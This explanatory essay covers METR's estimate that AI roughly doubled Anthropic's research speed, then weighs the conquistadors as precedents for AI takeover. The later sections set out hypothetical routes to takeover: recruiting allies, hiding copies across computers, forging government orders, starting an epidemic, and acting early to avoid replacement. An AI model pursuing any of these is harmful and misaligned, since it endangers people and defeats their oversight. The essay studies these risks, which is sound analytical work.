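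Six months of data are a weak basis for such a forecast. Claude probably started with the tasks that were easiest to hand over. A share that rises quickly at first has to rise more slowly before it reaches 100 per cent, and the last few per cent could take longer than all the rest.

### What Anthropic had told the public

METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's public ones. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to register further improvement.

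METR also read a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. The private version's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

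Most readers would take "less than 2" to mean something much smaller than 1.97, though the description is correct. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, and its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

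The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for how much AI accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, wrote in November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" as well. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to the policy.

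Anthropic had reasons to overestimate or underestimate the speedup. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and investors might value fast progress. But its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, and a high estimate could trigger the company's own safety rules.

### Redactions, easy tests and a slow start

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but he thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it and would make the risks worse.

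METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Mowshowitz inferred from this that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence. That is possible, but METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

Outsiders could instead look for acceleration in public records. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tried this for METR in August, using data on discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. But public records cannot include the methods that Anthropic keeps secret, which matter most for its own speed. A rise in mathematical discoveries could also come from mathematicians using AI more, even if AI companies were improving their models no faster than before.

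The evidence that METR could publish also has weaknesses. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may be a poor measure of skills such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, in which case a return to its normal rate would look like acceleration. If that normal rate was 25 per cent higher than the one METR measured, for example, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

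METR could also have underestimated the change. Some of the growth rates it saw had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become in practice.

### From a doubling to an explosion

Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. A single doubling is weak evidence for that. If Claude doubled the speed of research and its help then stayed at that level, Anthropic would make two years of progress every year, but its research would not keep accelerating.

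Progress could also slow again. In the economists' growth model, when returns to research are 0.8, each doubling of software efficiency takes 19 per cent longer than the last. After four more doublings, progress would return to its original speed unless Anthropic added enough staff and chips to compensate.

METR's result can be used to estimate the strength of the feedback loop without staff surveys. The table uses the same formula as Cunningham and his colleagues, and assumes that AI's contribution to research speed grew over the 16-point rise in the capabilities index from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8.

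| Source of progress before October 2025 | Speed-up of methods and data due to AI | Strength if software efficiency triples each year | Strength if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely better methods and data | 1.8 times | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Half extra computing, half better methods and data | 2.6 times | 0.39 | 0.81 |

All four figures are below 1, the threshold for an explosion. They would double if the whole speed-up had come over the last eight points, and both figures in the right-hand column would reach or pass the threshold. They would be lower if the speed-up was spread over more than 16 points, which is likely, because the unreleased models are stronger than Opus 4.8. METR's estimates are also uncertain, so the calculation can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. But it suggests that research can double in speed while the feedback is still too weak to sustain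 itself.

The result is stronger evidence against confident scepticism. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and because progress depends on growth in computing. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's central estimate is right, diminishing returns were too weak to prevent a doubling once AI was doing much of the work.

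A second measurement a year later would be much more informative. If Anthropic's progress were then four times as fast as before October 2025, without faster growth in its staff or computing, the feedback would clearly be getting stronger. If progress were still about twice as fast, AI's help would look more like a one-time gain.

### A lead over other companies

If only one company doubled its pace, it would gain a year of ordinary progress on its rivals every year. METR studied only Anthropic, so its report does not measure how much other companies sped up. OpenAI, for one, has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. McCandlish's worry about a road map implies that competitors could copy at least some of what made Anthropic faster, in which case part of its lead depends on secrecy.

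Secrecy also affects how soon anyone outside the industry can respond. Anthropic finished training the first of the three new models in July, but the public didn't learn until November how the models had changed the trend. A government that judged the company only by its released models would have had much less reason to think progress was speeding up.

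## The conquest of Mexico and Peru as a model for taking power

Even if a machine surpassed people in speed, problem solving, use of information and self-improvement, it would start out in somebody else's data centre, with no army, no territory and little money. A common view is that it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined to take power.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, challenged this view with three episodes from the sixteenth century. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), he argued that small groups with a modest advantage had conquered far larger societies, sometimes within a few years.

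### Three small armies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million inhabitants, over 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés fought some of the peoples he met on the way and allied with others. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him in the capital. Cortés took Moctezuma hostage in his own palace and ruled through him.

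The expedition was illegal, so the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlán rose against the Spaniards, who fled by night with heavy losses. The Spaniards returned in May 1521 and took the city that August.

Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, agreed to meet him because Pizarro said he came in peace. Pizarro's men killed the emperor's attendants and captured Atahualpa, and for months Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner. He later killed Atahualpa, took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of local allies, and installed a puppet ruler, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and led a revolt that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. The Spanish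 did not gain full control until 1572.

The third commander, Afonso de Albuquerque, captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers. He wanted to control the sea trade and did not try to rule the inland empires. His opponents had gunpowder too, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did.

### Better technology and more practice

Kokotajlo thought that technology explained part of this success, but Spanish equipment had limits. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords, and that many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Before reading any histories of the conquest, he had guessed in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that armour mattered most,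 followed by horses, steel weapons and guns. He gave himself a 20 per cent chance of having the order right.

He doubted that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He suggested that they would have lacked experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast. Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with such invaders and misjudged what they would dare to do.

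Kokotajlo inferred that an AI system might not need revolutionary weapons to take power. Better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda might be enough if the system also had about the same advantage in strategy and diplomacy as the conquistadors had over their opponents. He cautioned that a few historical cases don't prove anything about AI.

### Allies, smallpox and civil war

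In the last battle, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlán with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so about 99 per cent of the attackers came from Mexico. There were between 80,000 and 300,000 defenders, and the two armies may have been equally large.

Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never conquered. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés and then joined him in September 1519, before he reached the capital, though Kokotajlo's summary dates the alliance to the retreat of 1520. Without them, the survivors of that retreat would have had nowhere safe to go. The alliance also served the Tlaxcalans, who were using Cortés against an old enemy. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk cited Matthew Restall's history *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* for the point that the peoples of Mexico were hostile to one another and looked for allies themselves.

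The conquest of Mexico suggests that a small group can tip the balance between two large ones and end up ruling both, because each victory brings new allies for the next battle. Kokotajlo's talk comes close to this reading, since he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conquest is poor evidence that 500 people can defeat several million.

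Disease is the most common alternative explanation. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's essay, one commenter argued that epidemics had made native societies easy to conquer before Cortés arrived. Kokotajlo replied that in Mexico smallpox came later, with the force sent to arrest Cortés. By the time the epidemic reached Tenochtitlán, Cortés had already held an emperor hostage and lost him. The disease killed his allies as well as his enemies, and he still had to fight hard for the city.

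The timing supports Kokotajlo on the first part of the campaign, but smallpox mattered more in the second. It killed the emperor Cuitláhuac, whose forces had driven the Spaniards out, about 80 days into his reign, and it struck the city while Cortés was rebuilding his army. Kokotajlo also granted that disease may have helped the Spaniards dominate their allies later. The native population fell for decades while settlers kept arriving from Spain.

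In Peru, an epidemic and a civil war came before the invasion. Atahualpa had just defeated his brother Huáscar when Pizarro reached him, and many of Huáscar's supporters were glad to see Atahualpa captured. Pizarro did not cause the war, and if he had invaded ten years earlier, he would have faced a united empire.

Both conquerors also received reinforcements. Despite his losses, Cortés had twice as many Spaniards in 1521 as in 1519, mainly because he had taken over the force sent to arrest him. More men reached Pizarro from Panama, and although the Incas could destroy a column of Spaniards, they could not attack the ports that sent replacements. Kokotajlo wrote that the conquests were more or less complete without support from home, which is true if it means that Spain never sent a national army.

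Albuquerque is the most useful case for Kokotajlo, because neither plague nor civil war explains his victories. But Kokotajlo's claim that Albuquerque had completed the Portuguese plan by 1513 is overstated. Albuquerque took Goa and Malacca, but his attack on Aden failed that year, which left the trade route through the Red Sea open. He seized ports from the sea, which is a smaller achievement than ruling the countries behind them, and he had better ships and more support from home than Cortés and Pizarro.

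Kokotajlo thought that three such conquests from one small region in one period could hardly be a coincidence, and that there had been few failures. Asked about failures after his talk, he estimated that 6 to 12 parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or the like, which nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro. Expeditions with the same technology and experience could therefore also fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés defeated on the coast in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived.

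The accounts of the conquest may also be biased. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the native population. These writers had reasons to exaggerate the number of enemies and play down how much the Spaniards depended on allies.

### What a machine could copy

Allies are the easiest of these advantages to imagine for a machine. It could offer to help a government, party or company against an existing enemy. Kokotajlo imagined a war in which one side has AI advisers, and the advisers end up in charge. Such an alliance might last longer than the changes of opinion that AI systems produced in experiments, because both the machine and its ally would gain from it. The machine would also need money. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) mentions a language model with an account on X that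 asked for funds to hire a server and now holds over $50 million in cryptocurrency donated by its audience. However, giving money is a much smaller commitment than following orders in a war.

A machine could also add to its forces by copying its software, while a human adult takes about 20 years to raise. But every copy needs chips and electricity. Cortés could draw on bases that the Aztecs could not reach, whereas a machine's data centres would mostly be in its opponents' territory. The machine would need to hide its copies on many computers or find a state willing to protect them.

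Pizarro was lucky that the Inca had been fighting a civil war, but a machine could wait for a similar crisis. Waiting is risky, because people might discover its plans or build a stronger rival.

The smallpox epidemic was also luck for Cortés, who neither planned nor understood it. A machine could not catch the disease and might try to start an epidemic on purpose, but it would still need a laboratory and people or robots to work in it. It would also be killing the workers who kept its power stations running, unless it had already replaced them.

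Experience is harder for a machine to copy, because no machine has taken over a country. Kokotajlo suggested that greater intelligence might make up for this. A machine could read about every conquest in history, but so can the people defending against it, whereas the Aztecs had no accounts of Cortés to learn from. Such advance knowledge can matter a great deal. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan was far behind the Western powers in military technology, but its leaders knew how badly China had done against Britain. They bought and copied Western weapons, and Japan kept its independence.

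Taking a ruler hostage might also achieve less today. Atahualpa's soldiers held back partly because an attack could have led the Spanish to kill him. Most modern states have rules for replacing a captured leader within hours. The closest modern equivalent might be seizing the communications a government uses to give orders, or forging the orders.

### Capability and power

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that discussions of superintelligence should focus instead on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools and technology.

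On this view, people lose control only if a capable system gains power and then uses it against them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about keeping it from gaining power, and so try to give it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate instead on keeping systems from gaining power. Their methods include giving each system only the permissions it needs, auditing and monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety limit.

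Dwarkesh Patel writes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The mistake of conflating intelligence* that he had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains. Someone replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, closely followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Presidents achieve a great deal because other people carry out their orders. A machine that was better than any president at every mental task would not automatically have anyone to command.

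The conquistadors show that this gap is real but that a capable stranger can close it. Cortés held no office in Mexico, and his own superiors wanted him under arrest. He gained obedience gradually, by winning battles and offering each ally something it wanted. After winning, he left many local rulers and their tribute systems in place, so he didn't need enough Spaniards to run the country. Limits on a machine's permissions would make such a rise harder, but only if the people in charge of those limits saw no advantage in relaxing them.

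Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to help, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be good business. They accept that companies will always be tempted to hand larger tasks to AI, and they also want regulation. They leave military AI out of their analysis. Armies have the strongest reasons to give machines weapons and let them act quickly, so their optimism does not cover the case that matters most for a conquest.

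### Organised humanity with AI tools

An AI system that tried to take power would face governments and companies with AI of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject comparisons between an AI system and an unaided person. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help, except in speed, which they think rarely matters. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they argue that people can build narrow tools for the fast parts and keep control of the rest.

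Chess is a difficult example for them, because they concede that a person paired with a chess engine can hardly do better than play the engine's moves. If planning a war were like chess in this respect, people with AI tools would have to either follow advice they could not evaluate or make worse decisions than the enemy. The tools would also have to be loyal, since a government would gain little from an AI adviser that was a copy of the machine it was fighting.

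Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would lose to a superintelligent AI anyway. According to AI Frontiers, they think even a machine at the level of a "moderately genius human" could win, because it could copy itself almost at once, think faster than people and work without rest. They accept that nobody can predict how it would win, but point out that people can be sure the chess program Stockfish will beat any human without being able to predict its moves.

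That confidence holds when both sides start with equal pieces, but not at long odds like those at which Leela sometimes lost. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in part that the machine would make up for a weak start by inventing new technology, especially in biology. According to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, they expect control over the physical world to grow as much within months as it did in the last two centuries. They argue that the main difficulty in biology is understanding the language of DNA, and that making the tools is less of a problem. Where that is true, faster thinking would help enormously, though Kelly's objection would still apply to designs that need repeated tests in living cells.

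Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* bases its argument on the number of AI systems instead. It compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Such a population would be dangerous even if none of its members were cleverer than the best humans. *Some thoughts on “AI could defeat all of us combined”* objects that this assumes the systems can coordinate smoothly. The copies of Claude that translated Bun got in one another's way even though they all had the same task. A secret plan among millions of copies would be harder to coordinate, though people could not coordinate a defence perfectly either.

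In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave a reason to expect machines to do better here. He discussed the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and might have tried to dominate the world. He suggested that human organisations hold back from such attempts partly because their members disagree, fear the consequences and are unsure of success. A machine whose copies all shared one goal would have less internal disagreement, but it would face the same consequences and uncertainty.

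### Rivals that share the gain

If several companies or states have similar machines, each may stop the others from dominating. Bostrom replied that this depends on how quickly the machines improve. If the leading project is a few months ahead, its rivals can stay close if the rise to superintelligence takes years, but the leader will finish before they start if it takes days. The economic models suggest that a small lead grows only if progress accelerates, and the measurements at Anthropic in 2026 could not show whether progress would keep accelerating.

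In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that similar systems can have very different effects. Their example is a nuclear chain reaction. After a hundred rounds, 1,000 neutrons become about 7,200 if each leads to 1.02 new ones on average, but only about 130 if each leads to 0.98. They think AI may have a comparable threshold, such as the ability to develop its own technologies, and that one system could cross it before the rest. They call this their best guess and say their argument doesn't require it.

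The guess is open to doubt. They point out that ChatGPT had no equal when OpenAI released it, but they also say that competitors later caught up. A first mover would need to use its lead to take control before its competitors caught up. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, notes that even the proponents of *AI 2027* expect several competing systems to become more capable and more power-seeking over years. That would give people many chances to catch them and take precautions.

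Yudkowsky and Soares add that several machines would be no better for humanity than one, because they could pursue power together at people's expense. The history of the conquistadors gives this some support. Pizarro's men fought each other in a civil war while still putting down Inca revolts, yet Spain kept Peru. The Tlaxcalans had reason to think they could use a few hundred foreigners to restore the balance of power in Mexico, but they ended up under Spanish rule.

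The Spaniards in Peru shared a king, a religion and a language, and expected to be better off under Spanish rule than under Inca rule. AI systems with different owners and goals might have nothing comparable to unite them. A system that expected to lose to a stronger rival might do better to warn people about that rival. Much would depend on whether people still controlled things the systems needed, such as chip factories, and whether they could tell which system was being honest.

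### Enough for a catastrophe

All of these objections concern domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this may be a much higher standard than the ability to destroy, because a ruler has to be safe from every existing or future attack. Kaj Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argued that it may therefore be unwise to consider only domination. A machine that destroyed much of humanity, and itself in the process, would cause a catastrophe without ever dominating the world.

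Sotala calls the lower standard a major strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other advantages to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), he gave the example of a machine that acts too early, fails to take over and still kills hundreds of millions of people.

A machine might have reasons to act early. Sotala pointed out that it might only want to act more freely, or to stop a stronger machine from taking over, rather than to rule the world. How good a chance of success it needed before trying would depend on its goals and on what it expected to happen if it waited. A system whose developers were about to replace it would lose little by trying, even if it would probably fail.

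The lower standard doesn't require an intelligence explosion either. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala described four routes to a decisive advantage. In three, a single system quickly becomes powerful through spare hardware, faster thinking or self-improvement. In the fourth, people gradually hand over control of the economy because AI does the work better. The routes can combine, since a system that already managed much of the economy could later find a way to become far more powerful. Sotala added in a 2019 chapter that the abilities needed for a catastrophe could appear anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence.

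The argument implies that rivals increase the danger. Twenty evenly matched machines may prevent one another from dominating the world, but each could still do enormous damage. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 18 per cent.

The lower standard makes it harder to argue that superintelligence is a special danger, because states with large nuclear arsenals already meet it. Deterrence has so far helped to keep those states from using their arsenals, but whether a machine could be deterred depends on whether it values anything that people could threaten. The lower standard also makes some common defences more useful. Vaccines, spare power stations and secure software limit the damage from an attack by a machine, a state or a terrorist. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject most of the case for superintelligence,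 also recommend resilience as the main protection against catastrophe.

Narváez's expedition of 1520 shows how the two standards differ. He failed to arrest Cortés, lost an eye in the fighting and spent years as a prisoner, so he gained no power in Mexico. But the smallpox his ships brought spread across the country and killed a large part of its population.
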